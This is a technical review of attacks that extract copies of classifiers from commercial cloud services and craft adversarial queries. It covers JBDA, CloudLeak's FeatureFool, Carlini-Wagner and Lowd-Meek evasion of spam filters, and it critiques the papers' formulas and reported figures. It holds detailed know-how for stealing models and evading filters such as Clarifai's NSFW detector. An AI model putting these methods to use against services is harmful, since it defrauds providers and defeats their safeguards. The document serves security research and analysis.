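The margin also has no effect if $c$ is too small. With $c = 3$, the solver in this example lowers the loss to zero, and $M$ determines where it stops. With $c = 1$, the objective is $p^2 + 4 - 2p + M$. Here $M$ only adds a constant, so the minimum is at $p = 1$ for any positive $M$. Yu and colleagues recommend the smallest value of $c$ and want the triplet loss to stay above zero. But while the loss is above zero, changing $M$ slightly does not change the solution, which is hard to reconcile with using $M$ to control confidence.

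They set the margin from the spread of the source's class:

$$M = \alpha - \frac{1}{n^2 - n}\sum_{i,j} \|\phi_K(x_i) - \phi_K(x_j)\|_2, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The sum runs over pairs of the $n$ images in that class, so the second term is the average feature distance between two of them. An average of 0.3 gives a margin of 0.2, but an average of 0.8 gives a margin of $-0.3$, and the loss then reaches zero while the features are still closer to the source's than to the guide's. Distances in a layer with thousands of features can easily exceed 0.5 unless the attacker rescales them. When Yu and colleagues tested their attack against a detector, they instead set $M$ to between 0.1 and 0.8 times the feature distance between the source and the adversarial example.

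### Two gaps in the description

Jin, Yu and Ho's slides for the Black Hat security conference, *CloudLeak*, divide FeatureFool into three steps. The attacker extracts the features, computes a *class salience map* to decide which of them to change, and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes them. Yu and colleagues present the map as one way FeatureFool differs from earlier attacks on features. But neither the objective nor the triplet loss contains a term for the map, so implementing the published formulas produces a method without it.

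Yu and colleagues also do not specify which layer to use as $K$. If $K$ is a frozen layer, its features are the same in every round, and the objective uses nothing else from the surrogate. FeatureFool would then produce the same query from a given source and guide in every round, regardless of the victim's answers. The victim's answers can affect later queries only if $K$ is one of the retrained layers, or if the attacker uses the salience map or selects examples by the surrogate's confidence.

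The paper is also inconsistent about which layers the attacker retrains. When describing training, Yu and colleagues freeze the convolutional layers and retrain only the last few fully connected ones, but in an earlier passage on active learning, they describe using the queries to retrain the convolutional layers.

### Other ways to make the queries

Yu and colleagues compared FeatureFool with four other sources of queries. The simplest is random images from a related domain, sent without perturbation. These are a useful baseline because the surrogate is pre-trained in every case, so any advantage over random images should come from the perturbations.

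Projected gradient descent does not stop at the boundary, so some of its examples may end up well inside another class.

The Carlini-Wagner attack gives the attacker more control through $\kappa$, the margin by which the chosen wrong class $t$ should outscore the others. If $Z_i(x')$ is the surrogate's score for class $i$ before the network converts its scores to probabilities, the term $g$ in the attack's objective is

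$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, this term stops falling once the score of class $t$ matches the highest score among the other classes, so the image ends up close to the surrogate's boundary. Unlike FeatureFool's margin, $\kappa$ applies directly to the class scores, so it is a more natural way to target the boundary. Yu and colleagues argue that FeatureFool provides more information about the boundary because it varies the contribution of different features, but each method did better in some of their accuracy tests.

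Yu and colleagues don't report their value of $\kappa$, which matters when comparing experiments. Liang and colleagues used $\kappa = 40$ when they re-tested adversarial queries. A lead of 40 in these scores corresponds to odds of over $10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of the wrong class. Wherever the attack reached that margin, the surrogate gave the wrong class a probability close to 1, so these were not the low-confidence examples that CloudLeak calls for.

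FeatureAdversary, the other feature-based method, comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. It brings an image's features as close as possible to those of a guide image while keeping the change to every pixel below a limit $\eta$:

$$\min_{x'} \|\phi_K(x') - \phi_K(x_t)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty < \eta.$$

Small changes to an image can move its features a long way. Wiyatno and colleagues report that when Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the perturbed features, the results resembled the guide images. In the one-feature example, FeatureAdversary would push $p$ towards 4 until it hit the pixel limit, while FeatureFool with $M = 1$ and $c = 3$ would stop at 2.5. FeatureFool can therefore stop nearer the boundary if the attacker sets the margin well.

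### Selecting the least confident examples

Active learning is the basis for CloudLeak's selection rule. From a pool of candidates $D_u$, the attacker picks the one with the lowest confidence:

$$x^\star \in \arg\min_{x' \in D_u} \mathrm{conf}(x'; y, w).$$

Here $y$ is the class with the highest score, $w$ is the victim's weights and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the score for $y$. Of three images with top scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.52, the attacker would send the third.

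With only two classes, a top score near 0.5 means that the classes are nearly tied. With more classes, the rule can miss the images closest to a boundary. For example, it ranks an image with scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 ahead of one with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 because the first has a lower top score, even though the second is closer to a tie between two classes. Yu and colleagues call their method margin-based, but a rule based on the gap between the top two scores would fit that name better.

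A known weakness of selecting uncertain examples is that they may all be alike. Yu and colleagues say that adversarial examples add variety. Using new images in each round should also help, as should using different guides, which change the same source in different ways.

An attacker cannot follow the rule as Yu and colleagues wrote it. The attacker does not know the victim's weights and can learn the victim's confidence in an image only by sending it, which uses the query the rule is meant to save. In practice, the attacker can use the surrogate's confidence instead.

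The published loop has no selection step, so the attacker sends every perturbed image to the victim. $M$ and $\kappa$ may be meant to do the selecting by placing the examples near the surrogate's boundary. Even then, the loop differs from the theory. Yu and colleagues show the useful examples on both sides of the boundary, some still correctly classified and some just misclassified. But they also report that their examples fool the surrogate 100% of the time, which would put all of them on the misclassified side.

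### How close the queries are to the victim's boundary

Yu and colleagues write that the queries lie approximately on the victim's decision boundary, and they give a linear argument that such points are more useful than random ones. But the attacker crafts the queries on the surrogate, and a query near the surrogate's boundary is near the victim's only if the two boundaries are close together there. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether they were.

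In the four-input example of a perturbation that fails to transfer, the surrogate assigns the wrong class a probability of only 0.55 after FGSM, which makes the input an excellent query by the least-confidence rule. But the victim's probability for the correct class rises from 0.73 to 0.80, so the perturbation has moved the query away from the victim's boundary.

Yu and colleagues could have checked on real services whether their queries were near the victim's boundary, since all five providers they attacked returned confidence scores. The victim's top scores should have been lower for such queries than for random images. They reported the surrogates' accuracy instead, which can improve for other reasons.

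The two models' boundaries need not be close at first if they converge as the surrogate learns. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this gradual convergence an "ideal assumption" that most extraction attacks share. They doubt that it holds when queries are few, because a model trained on little data tends to overfit. Their paper proposes a rival attack, but the objection applies especially to CloudLeak's early rounds, when the surrogate has seen only a few hundred labels.

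CloudLeak may not need the assumption. Liang and colleagues describe its queries as coming from regions where the surrogate is highly uncertain. A label there is useful wherever the victim's boundary lies, because it shows which class the surrogate should assign. In the four-input example, the victim's confident answer would correct a surrogate that slightly favored the wrong class. A surrogate that is more accurate than one trained on random queries is therefore not evidence that the perturbations transferred.

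### Differences from JBDA

A CloudLeak attacker needs more at the start than a JBDA attacker. JBDA can begin with an untrained network and 100 digits drawn on a trackpad, from which it generates thousands of queries. CloudLeak requires a suitable pre-trained network and roughly as many images as queries, unless the attacker reuses images with different guides. For the facial expression test, Yu and colleagues drew on a dataset of 4,900 photographs and assumed that the attacker knew something about the victim's training data, but not the details.

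FeatureFool also requires the attacker to know each image's class, both to choose a guide from another class and to compute $M$. An untrained surrogate can't supply these classes in the first round, so the attacker would have to start with a labelled dataset or use queries on unperturbed images.

JBDA's plus step usually moves an image away from the surrogate's boundary, while CloudLeak moves it in the opposite direction, towards another class. JBDA also starts its next query from an image that the attacker has already perturbed, so changes can build up over several rounds, whereas CloudLeak starts each round with fresh images.

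JBDA uses only hard labels, while CloudLeak's threat model lets the attacker receive either labels or confidence scores. In their notation for the training data, Yu and colleagues pair each query $x'$ with the victim's full output, $f_v(x')$. If the victim scores a perturbed image of a sign 0.51 for "stop" and 0.49 for "yield", the surrogate can learn that the victim rates the two classes almost equally.

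Yu and colleagues wanted a free working copy of a paid service, whereas Papernot and colleagues wanted to fool the victim. Yu and colleagues judged their copy mainly by its accuracy, which is why Zhao, Zhang and colleagues class CloudLeak as an attack on accuracy.

Adversarial examples that transfer to the victim can harm a surrogate meant to perform the victim's task accurately. Suppose the attacker perturbs a photograph of a stop sign. If the perturbation does not transfer, the victim answers "stop", and the surrogate learns to classify the altered image correctly. If it does transfer, the victim answers "yield", and the surrogate trains on a wrong label, which may improve its agreement with the victim but teaches it to misread the sign.

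According to Yu and colleagues, a related limitation of their attack is that large perturbations "pollute" the training set and lower the surrogate's accuracy. FeatureAdversary and FeatureFool may both produce such perturbations. Yu and colleagues leave finding a better balance between perturbation size and surrogate performance to future work.

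## Tests against commercial cloud services

Papernot and colleagues tested JBDA on three commercial services, and Yu and colleagues tested CloudLeak on five. Both groups attacked through the provider's ordinary interface, usually without knowing what kind of model was behind it. But they had created seven of the nine victim models themselves, by uploading public data and having the service train a classifier on it. Providers had trained the other two, both in the CloudLeak tests, on their own data.

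### JBDA on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

For the first test, Papernot and colleagues opened an account with MetaMind and uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits. MetaMind chose the architecture and training method automatically. After 36 hours it returned a classifier that gave only hard labels, as the attack assumes.

On all 10,000 MNIST test images, perturbed at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the transfer rate was 84.24% for the surrogate that started from MNIST digits and 78.72% for the one that started from trackpad digits. The trackpad result is the stronger evidence because that surrogate was trained without any MNIST images.

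The victim's errors were concentrated in a few classes. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s, and at larger values it classified most digits as 4s or 8s. The attacker could cause misclassifications but had little control over which wrong class the victim returned.

The tests on Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API followed the same plan. Both services trained a digit classifier on the uploaded MNIST data. Amazon's classifier reached 92.17% accuracy and Google's about 92%. Amazon also returned probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues discarded. They started from 100 MNIST test images and trained a neural network and a logistic regression as surrogates for each victim. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that the victim misclassified at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. For the 2,000-query row, they used alternating steps and reservoir sampling.

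| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 (refined) | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

At Amazon's price of $1 per 10,000 predictions, 800 queries cost eight cents. Google let model owners charge other users for predictions, with a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries according to Tramèr and colleagues. The same attack on a model sold at that price would cost 40 cents.

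Amazon's model was a logistic regression, according to its documentation. Papernot and colleagues think this explains why the attack worked so well on it, and why the logistic regression surrogate did better than the neural network at 800 queries. They could not find out what type of model Google used. They call Google's model somewhat more robust, which fits the 800-query row. But at 6,400 queries, Google's model misclassified adversarial examples made with the neural-network surrogate slightly more often than Amazon's did.

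They also credit the refinements with raising transfer while reducing queries. But 2,000 queries with the refinements produced higher transfer than 6,400 without them only for the logistic regression used against Google. For the other three pairs of model and service, transfer fell by 0.6 to 5.6 points, a small loss given that the attack used over two thirds fewer queries.

These rates don't show how much of the attack's success came from extraction and how much from ordinary transfer between two models trained on the same task. The researchers report no comparison with a surrogate trained on digits with their true labels, without querying the victim. Adversarial examples from such a surrogate might have fooled the services nearly as often, since those from an independently trained logistic regression usually fooled the researchers' local decision tree. More queries helped the neural-network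 surrogates, by 9 points on Amazon and 13 on Google, but extra training data with true labels might have helped too.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to harden Google's model by adding many adversarial examples to its training data. The hardened model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary test digits, but 100% of the adversarial ones made after six rounds of JBDA. Proper adversarial training makes new examples at every training step, which Google's interface did not allow, so the experiment tested only a cruder version of the defense.

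*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) explains that customers train the Prediction API, the service used in the Google test, on their own data, whereas Google trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own. Someone attacking Cloud Vision would not know what the training images looked like. In the JBDA tests, the victim models were trained on MNIST, which also supplied the attacker's test images and most of the seeds.

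Some later surrogate attacks were also tested on simple hosted models. In *DaST* (2020), the attacker generates queries without any real images. The live target was the example digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, which was only 91.93% accurate and which the paper calls too simple. *DST* (2022) also used an Azure example model to compare its attack with others.

### How large a perturbation of 0.3 is on a digit

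MNIST pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is 30% of the full range, or about 77 of the 256 grey levels. In the worst case, FGSM raises the black background to 0.3 and lowers the white stroke to 0.7, so the contrast drops from 1.0 to 0.4.

Papernot and colleagues count the attack as successful because a person can still read such a digit. But the change is easy to see, because the background turns from solid black into patches of grey. The result does not show that an invisible change would fool these services.

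The provider's software could also remove much of the perturbation by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. A background pixel raised to 0.3 would return to 0, and a stroke pixel lowered to 0.7 would return to 1. Only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8, mostly at the edges of strokes, could end up with the wrong value. Rounding no longer works at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, because the attacker could turn the whole image a uniform grey, which no classifier could read.

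Transfer depends heavily on $\varepsilon$ in this range. On a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, the transfer rate was 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 85.22% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The high rates on the commercial services therefore apply to large perturbations of small, simple images.

### CloudLeak on five providers

Yu and colleagues attacked six models. They trained four of them by uploading public datasets of road signs, flowers and faces to Microsoft Custom Vision, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Google AutoML Vision. The other two were finished commercial products, Clarifai's filter for images that are not safe for work (NSFW) and Face++'s classifier of facial expressions. These two are the most realistic tests of either attack, because the researchers did not know what data the providers had used.

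The table gives the accuracy of each victim and of its surrogate at the largest budget, with queries made by FeatureFool.

| Provider and task | Test images | Victim accuracy (%) | Surrogate accuracy (%) | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, road signs | 8,000 | 77.93 | 76.05 | 2,150 | $2.15 |
| Microsoft, flowers | 1,020 | 90.69 | 88.14 | 2,550 | $7.65 |
| Clarifai, NSFW | about 1,000 | 92.10 | 91.60 | 1,500 | $1.80 |
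| Face++, expressions | about 1,010 | 72.10 | 70.76 | 2,000 | $1.00 |
| IBM, faces | 830 | 84.94 | 83.73 | 3,320 | not given |
| Google, flowers | 1,020 | 89.22 | 88.14 | 2,550 | not given |

Every surrogate came within three percentage points of its victim's accuracy, and the queries for each listed attack cost at most eight dollars. That figure excludes the cost of the labelled images that FeatureFool needs.

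An attacker who has labelled images may not need the victim model. With 2,550 flower photographs and the name of each flower, they could fine-tune the same pre-trained ResNet50 on the true labels without paying for queries. Yu and colleagues do not report how accurate that model would be, so it is unclear how much of the 88.14% came from Microsoft's answers. The same comparison would be even more useful for Clarifai, because the researchers had collected equal numbers of safe and unsafe images and so already knew the labels.

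### FeatureFool compared with other queries

For four of the victims, Yu and colleagues compared all five sources of queries: random images, projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini-Wagner (CW), FeatureAdversary (FA) and FeatureFool (FF). The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in percent.

| Victim | Queries | Random | PGD | CW | FA | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, road signs | 430 | 10.21 | 10.49 | 12.10 | 11.64 | 15.96 |
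| | 1,290 | 45.30 | 59.91 | 61.25 | 49.25 | 66.91 |
| | 2,150 | 70.03 | 72.20 | 74.94 | 71.30 | 76.05 |
| Microsoft, flowers | 510 | 26.27 | 27.84 | 29.41 | 28.14 | 31.86 |
| | 1,530 | 64.02 | 68.14 | 69.22 | 68.63 | 72.35 |
| | 2,550 | 79.22 | 83.24 | 89.20 | 84.12 | 88.14 |
| Clarifai, NSFW | 500 | 65.10 | 66.20 | 71.50 | 66.20 | 76.20 |
| | 1,000 | 72.30 | 74.90 | 85.10 | 75.00 | 87.10 |
| | 1,500 | 76.10 | 78.50 | 89.70 | 80.20 | 91.60 |
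| Face++, expressions | 680 | 26.10 | 30.19 | 42.08 | 37.05 | 44.00 |
| | 1,360 | 43.14 | 50.19 | 67.23 | 60.29 | 65.33 |
| | 2,000 | 58.10 | 62.00 | 71.19 | 64.10 | 70.76 |

Random images did worst in every row. At the largest budgets, FeatureFool beat them by 6.0 points on road signs, 8.9 on flowers, 15.5 on NSFW images and 12.7 on expressions. FeatureFool reached 76.20% on Clarifai's filter with 500 queries, while random images needed 1,500 to reach 76.10%.

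Random images account for most of what the surrogates learned. On road signs, the random-image surrogate reached 90% of the victim's accuracy with 2,150 queries. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network on any relevant images already produces a fairly accurate surrogate, and adversarial perturbations improve it further.

Yu and colleagues write that the advantage of adversarial examples shrinks as the number of queries increases. FeatureFool's lead shrank in only two of the four tests, and only after first growing. It went from 5.8 points to 21.6 to 6.0 on road signs, and from 17.9 to 22.2 to 12.7 on expressions. In the other two tests it kept growing, from 5.6 to 8.3 to 8.9 on flowers and from 11.1 to 14.8 to 15.5 on NSFW images.

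FeatureFool's advantage should rise and then fall if all the surrogates eventually approach the victim's accuracy. With 430 queries, an attacker has only ten images for each of the 43 road signs, too few for any method to work well. With enough queries, random images should catch up. The flower and NSFW tests may have stopped before that point. If so, tests with more queries would have shown how much FeatureFool saves in the long run.

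The results are too close to establish whether FeatureFool or Carlini-Wagner works better. FeatureFool was ahead in nine of the twelve rows, but at the largest budget Carlini-Wagner led by 1.06 points on flowers (11 of 1,020 test images) and by about four images on expressions. With only 1,020 test images, chance alone can move an accuracy near 88% by a point or so. Yu and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so the effect of randomness in training is unknown.

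Carlini-Wagner and FeatureFool did clearly better than PGD and FeatureAdversary at the largest budgets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to $\kappa$ and $M$, the settings meant to place the queries near the victim's boundary. But the two methods also try to keep the perturbation as small as possible, so their queries may look more like the ordinary images in the test set. That could also explain why they beat PGD and FeatureAdversary, though not why they beat random images, which have no perturbation.

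### Figures that do not match

The flower tests on Microsoft and Google leave the size of FeatureFool's advantage in doubt. Both used the same data, the same type of surrogate and 2,550 queries, and the FeatureFool surrogate reached 88.14% accuracy in each. But the surrogate trained on random images reached 79.22% on Microsoft and only 60.10% on Google, so FeatureFool's lead was about 9 points in one test and 28 in the other. The accuracies of the two victim models differed by less than two points, which hardly explains the 19-point gap between the baselines. With a single run of each test, it is unclear which lead is more typical.

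Other figures in the paper conflict as well. At 2,150 queries, the FeatureFool surrogate's accuracy on road signs is 76.05% in the main results and 74.25% in the comparison with rival attacks. At 1,290 queries, the two figures are 66.91% and 62.75%. If these come from separate runs, they suggest that repeating an experiment can change the result by two to four points, more than most of the differences between FeatureFool and Carlini-Wagner.

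The accuracy of the flower victim model on Microsoft is given as 90.69% in the results and 92.01% in the text. The prices work out to one dollar per 1,000 queries for road signs and three dollars for flowers, although both models ran on Custom Vision. Yu and colleagues repeat both prices in their conference slides without explaining the difference.

### What the accuracies say about agreement

Yu and colleagues aimed to copy the victim models' function, but they report accuracy, not how often each copy agrees with its victim. On road signs, that agreement could be anywhere from 54% to 98%. They already had both models' answers, so they could have calculated the exact agreement without further queries.

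For Clarifai, the accuracies are more informative because its filter has only two classes. Two models that are both wrong about an image must give the same answer, so they disagree only where exactly one is wrong. The victim was wrong on 7.9% of the images and the FeatureFool surrogate on 8.4%, so they disagreed on at most 16.3% and agreed on at least 83.7%. The random-image surrogate was wrong on 23.9%, so it disagreed with the victim on at least $23.9 - 7.9 = 16.0\%$ and agreed on at most 84.0%. FeatureFool almost certainly produced the more faithful copy in that test.

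It is still unclear why the queries worked. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the victim models misclassified the perturbed images, which would have shown directly how many of the perturbations transferred. They also do not report whether the finished surrogates could produce adversarial examples that fool the victim models.

### CloudLeak's comparison with rival attacks

Yu and colleagues also ran three earlier attacks against the Microsoft, Clarifai and Face++ models, using the same surrogate architectures. On flowers, their version of JBDA reached 81.76% accuracy with 2,550 queries, compared with 88.14% for FeatureFool. They say their attack matched JBDA's accuracy with 2,000 queries, about a fifth fewer. In an overview table at the start of the paper, they rate JBDA's accuracy as "low", which is inconsistent with their own test, where its surrogate reached 90% of the victim's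 accuracy.

JBDA also did slightly better than the 79.22% for random images. This is respectable for a method that builds its queries from a small set of seeds, but Yu and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used. They compared the attacks only on accuracy, which JBDA was not designed to maximize, so a comparison of transfer rates could have given a different result.

The attack by Tramèr and colleagues did much worse on road signs, with 15.97% accuracy after 2,150 queries and 25.17% after 5,000. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its line search, which looks for points near the boundary and produces many similar queries. The third method compared, Copycat CNN, uses the victim model to label large numbers of unperturbed images. On flowers, its accuracy rose from 15.10% with 510 queries to 78.92% with 3,000.

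Copycat's lower results may come from its choice of images. With 1,530 queries, it was 27.84 points behind FeatureFool, while random images from a related domain were only 8.3 points behind. If so, much of CloudLeak's lead over Copycat comes from relevant photographs, which any attacker could use without perturbing them. Oliynyk (2025) has since proposed a common threat model and a framework for comparing attacks on image classifiers in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*.

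### An independent test on Amazon and Face++

In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran further tests of perturbed queries on live services, with repeated runs and with agreement as the main measure. They attacked the facial expression classifiers of Amazon and Face++ with plain images, PGD examples and Carlini-Wagner examples, at budgets of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 queries, close to those in the CloudLeak tests.

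The results were much less favourable to perturbation. With 2,048 queries to Amazon on the FER+ dataset, plain images gave 44.56% agreement, PGD 49.35% and Carlini-Wagner 50.29%. On the RAF-DB dataset, plain images gave 45.94%, PGD 42.92% and Carlini-Wagner 46.91%. On Face++, with the same number of queries, plain images were ahead by about 2.5 points on RAF-DB and by 20 on FER+.

The 20-point gap is doubtful. Liang and colleagues report 67.79% agreement for plain images at both 512 and 2,048 queries, but elsewhere in the paper they report only 64.29% for the full dataset of about 3,000 images. Their Amazon figures are also inconsistent. In another experiment, 2,048 plain FER+ images gave 59.66% agreement, 15 points more than in the comparison with perturbed queries. The set-up of that comparison seems to have weakened the surrogates and may have affected the methods unequally.

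The test also differed from CloudLeak in ways that could reduce the benefit of perturbation. It did not include FeatureFool, used high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, and started its surrogates from random weights by default. The test is good evidence that perturbing images does not help reliably, but weaker evidence that CloudLeak's results were wrong.

Liang and colleagues also measured how often the two models gave the same label to adversarial examples. They had no access to the victims' gradients, so they must have made these examples on the surrogates. Agreement was between 13% and 24%, compared with about 14% or 13% for random guessing among seven or eight classes. A perturbation that changed the surrogate's label therefore seldom changed the victim's to the same one. The measure does not distinguish between cases where the victim kept its original label and cases where it switched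 to a third.

Perturbed queries often improved this kind of agreement, but it fell in 7 of the 24 comparisons with plain images. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the improvement was consistent.

Their comparison wrongly credits CloudLeak with 81% agreement and 58% accuracy on Face++. Those figures belong to the surrogate trained on random images, and the 81% is that surrogate's accuracy divided by the victim's, $58.10 / 72.10$, which is not a measure of agreement.

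Nobody can repeat these tests exactly, because providers change their models. Liang and colleagues compared stored answers from 2020 and 2021 and found that Microsoft's expression classifier had changed its label for about 4% of FER+ images, and Google's for about 9% of images in another dataset. If a test gives a different result a few years later, the reason may be that the provider changed the victim model.

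### Disclosure and later tests

Papernot and colleagues disclosed their attack to MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and noted that they had attacked only models in their own accounts. Yu and colleagues contacted Clarifai and Face++ in December 2019, and Microsoft, IBM and Google in January 2020, a month before they presented the paper. The only reply they mention came from Face++, which encouraged them to test its other services.

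Microsoft Custom Vision, which hosted two of CloudLeak's victims, is still running but will close. Microsoft promises in *What is Custom Vision?* to support existing customers until 25 September 2028. Customers had received the closure notice by October 2025, when Pruteanu (2025) quoted it in *How to migrate stamp and signature detection from customvision.ai?*. Microsoft has already closed its expression classifier, but Liang and colleagues attribute that to possible discrimination against the people it analysed rather than to extraction.

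*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports adversarial examples against image services from Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu, using only hard labels and about 10 to 20 queries per image. The attack is designed to fool the service on a given image, not to copy the model. At that rate, JBDA's 800 queries on Amazon would be enough for 40 to 80 images. After training a surrogate, a JBDA attacker can make more examples without further queries, so the surrogate is worth building only for someone who wants to fool the service many times.

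Researchers have also applied extraction to language models. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, they recovered one layer of some of OpenAI's production models for less than $20 by calculating it from the probabilities that the interface returned. This approach is closer to the equation-solving of Tramèr and colleagues than to JBDA or CloudLeak.

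## Theory of boundary queries and transfer

The commercial tests show that perturbed queries can train a better surrogate than plain images, but not why. Yu and colleagues offer an argument about linear classifiers. The decision boundary of a two-class linear classifier with $p$ inputs is the hyperplane $w \cdot x + \beta = 0$. They argue that an attacker can recover the victim's boundary exactly from more than $p$ queries that lie on it, but would need many more random queries.

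The geometry is sound, and even $p$ points are enough as long as they do not all lie in a smaller flat set. With two inputs $a$ and $b$, for example, the points $(0.2, 0.6)$ and $(0.3, 0.9)$ fix the line $3a - b = 0$. But this calculation does not use the victim's labels, and it works only if the attacker already knows that both points are on the victim's boundary.

A CloudLeak attacker can aim only for the surrogate's boundary, which the attacker already knows, so finding the hyperplane through points on that boundary adds no information. Suppose that for an input $(a, b)$ the surrogate's score is $2a - b$ and the victim's is $3a - b$. A positive score means class 1 and a negative score means class 2. The points $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.8)$ are on the surrogate's boundary, and the victim assigns both to class 1. From these labels, the attacker learns that the victim's boundary lies further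 towards class 2, but not how much further.

### The cost of finding the boundary

An attacker can find a true boundary point by starting with two inputs that the victim labels differently, querying the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeating. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary along that line to within about 1/1,000 of the original distance between the inputs.

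CloudLeak's VGG19 surrogate takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 components. At ten labels per point, finding a hyperplane in that space would take about 1.5 million labels. A better search could not reduce this number much, because a label from a two-class victim carries at most one bit, and 150,528 numbers with ten bits of precision each contain about 1.5 million bits. Scores carry more information, but an attacker who used them to solve equations exactly, as Tramèr and colleagues did, would still need 150,529 queries. Yu and colleagues used between 1,500 and 3,320 queries in their largest tests.

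The linear argument therefore cannot explain CloudLeak's results if $p$ is the number of pixel values, but it is more plausible if $p$ is the number of features a pre-trained network computes. The layer that Yu and colleagues added to VGG19 has 480 features. If the victim's boundary were flat in a space of that size, 480 boundary points would determine it. Finding them would take about 4,800 hard labels, whereas an attacker with exact scores would need only 481 queries to determine the boundary. Yu and colleagues do not test whether their victims' boundaries are close to flat in the surrogate's features, but some reduction of this kind must account for much of the result. Photographs also occupy only a small part of pixel space, and a copy has to match the victim only there.

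*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues more broadly that much of the reported success of extraction comes from the data the attacker starts with. Extraction papers claim to copy complex models with one or two thousand queries, while research on active learning, which faces nearly the same problem, reports less impressive results. The random-image baselines in the CloudLeak tests fit this view, since they reached most of the surrogates' accuracy without any perturbation.

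### Line search and active learning

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) used line searches to attack linear spam filters using only hard labels. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The attacker changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the other message until the label flips, which identifies a feature that affects the label. The attacker then measures every other feature's weight relative to that feature's weight.

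For the victim with score $3a - b$, the attacker holds $b$ at 0.6 and uses a binary search along $a$ to find the boundary at $a = 0.2$. The attacker then raises $a$ to 0.3 and searches along $b$ for the point where the label flips, which is $b = 0.9$. An increase of 0.3 in $b$ cancels an increase of 0.1 in $a$, so the weight on $b$ is a third the size of the weight on $a$ and has the opposite sign. These two searches, of about ten labels each, recover the boundary without a surrogate or gradients. With more features, the attacker needs one search for each, and greater precision adds only a few labels to every search.

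Fooling a classifier can require much less knowledge than copying it. Lowd and Meek looked for a way past the filter that required little change to the message. If the penalty for changing a feature is proportional to the size of the change, the evasion with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the highest weight relative to its penalty per unit of change. When every feature is simply present or absent, determining whether a given feature matters is NP-complete, so no efficient method is likely to exist for all cases. The attacker can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the work to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, again without reconstructing the boundary.

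Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, treat extraction as a form of active learning in which the learner can make up its own inputs, so they can apply known results on how many labels a learner needs. If $u$ is the share of inputs on which the copy may disagree with the victim, learning a linear classifier with $d$ features from random examples takes on the order of $d/u$ labels. Under favourable assumptions about the data, active learning takes about $d\log(1/u)$. For 784 features and 1% disagreement, ignoring constants and smaller factors, these come to about 78,400 and 5,200 labels. In their experiments, they extracted most linear classifiers with nine cents' worth of Amazon queries, which is about 900 queries at the price they list.

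The reduction in queries can disappear for other kinds of victim. Suppose a victim with a single input between 0 and 1 flags only values from 0.41 to 0.42. A label of "not flagged" at 0.7 doesn't indicate which direction to search, so the attacker can't start with a binary search. They may need about 100 evenly spaced queries to hit the interval, and no other order is reliably faster. After the first hit, they can find both ends by binary search. An attacker who starts with one flagged example can skip the initial search for the interval, which is a good reason for JBDA to begin with seeds from every class.

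Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, expresses the cost of learning from labels alone as roughly

$$d \, k \log(1/u), \qquad 1 \le k \le 1/u.$$

Here $d$ measures how varied the family of possible victims is, and $k$ is the *disagreement coefficient*. For a given $r$, some classifiers differ from the victim on at most a share $r$ of inputs. The share of inputs on which at least one of these classifiers differs from the victim is divided by $r$, and $k$ is the largest value of this ratio over all $r$ of at least $u$. For a single threshold on a line, the ratio is at most 2. For narrow intervals that could be anywhere, the intervals that differ slightly from an almost empty victim together cover the whole line, so the ratio can approach $1/u$ and active learning loses its advantage.

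Gaikwad's worst-case proof assumes that the attacker's queries reach the decisive inputs only as often as ordinary traffic does, although elsewhere the paper lets the attacker send any query. This weakens the proof, because in its construction an attacker could query those inputs directly. The interval example does not depend on this assumption, because the attacker does not know which inputs to query, so the conclusion that labels can be very inefficient still holds for some families of victims.

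### Victims that reveal where the boundary is

Some services may explain a label with a *counterfactual*, the nearest input that the victim would put in another class. Others may decline to answer when an input is too close to the boundary. Gaikwad shows that either kind of response can reduce the number of queries to about $d\log(1/u)$, even where extraction from labels alone is inefficient, provided the boundary is regular enough for a binary search along each of $d$ directions.

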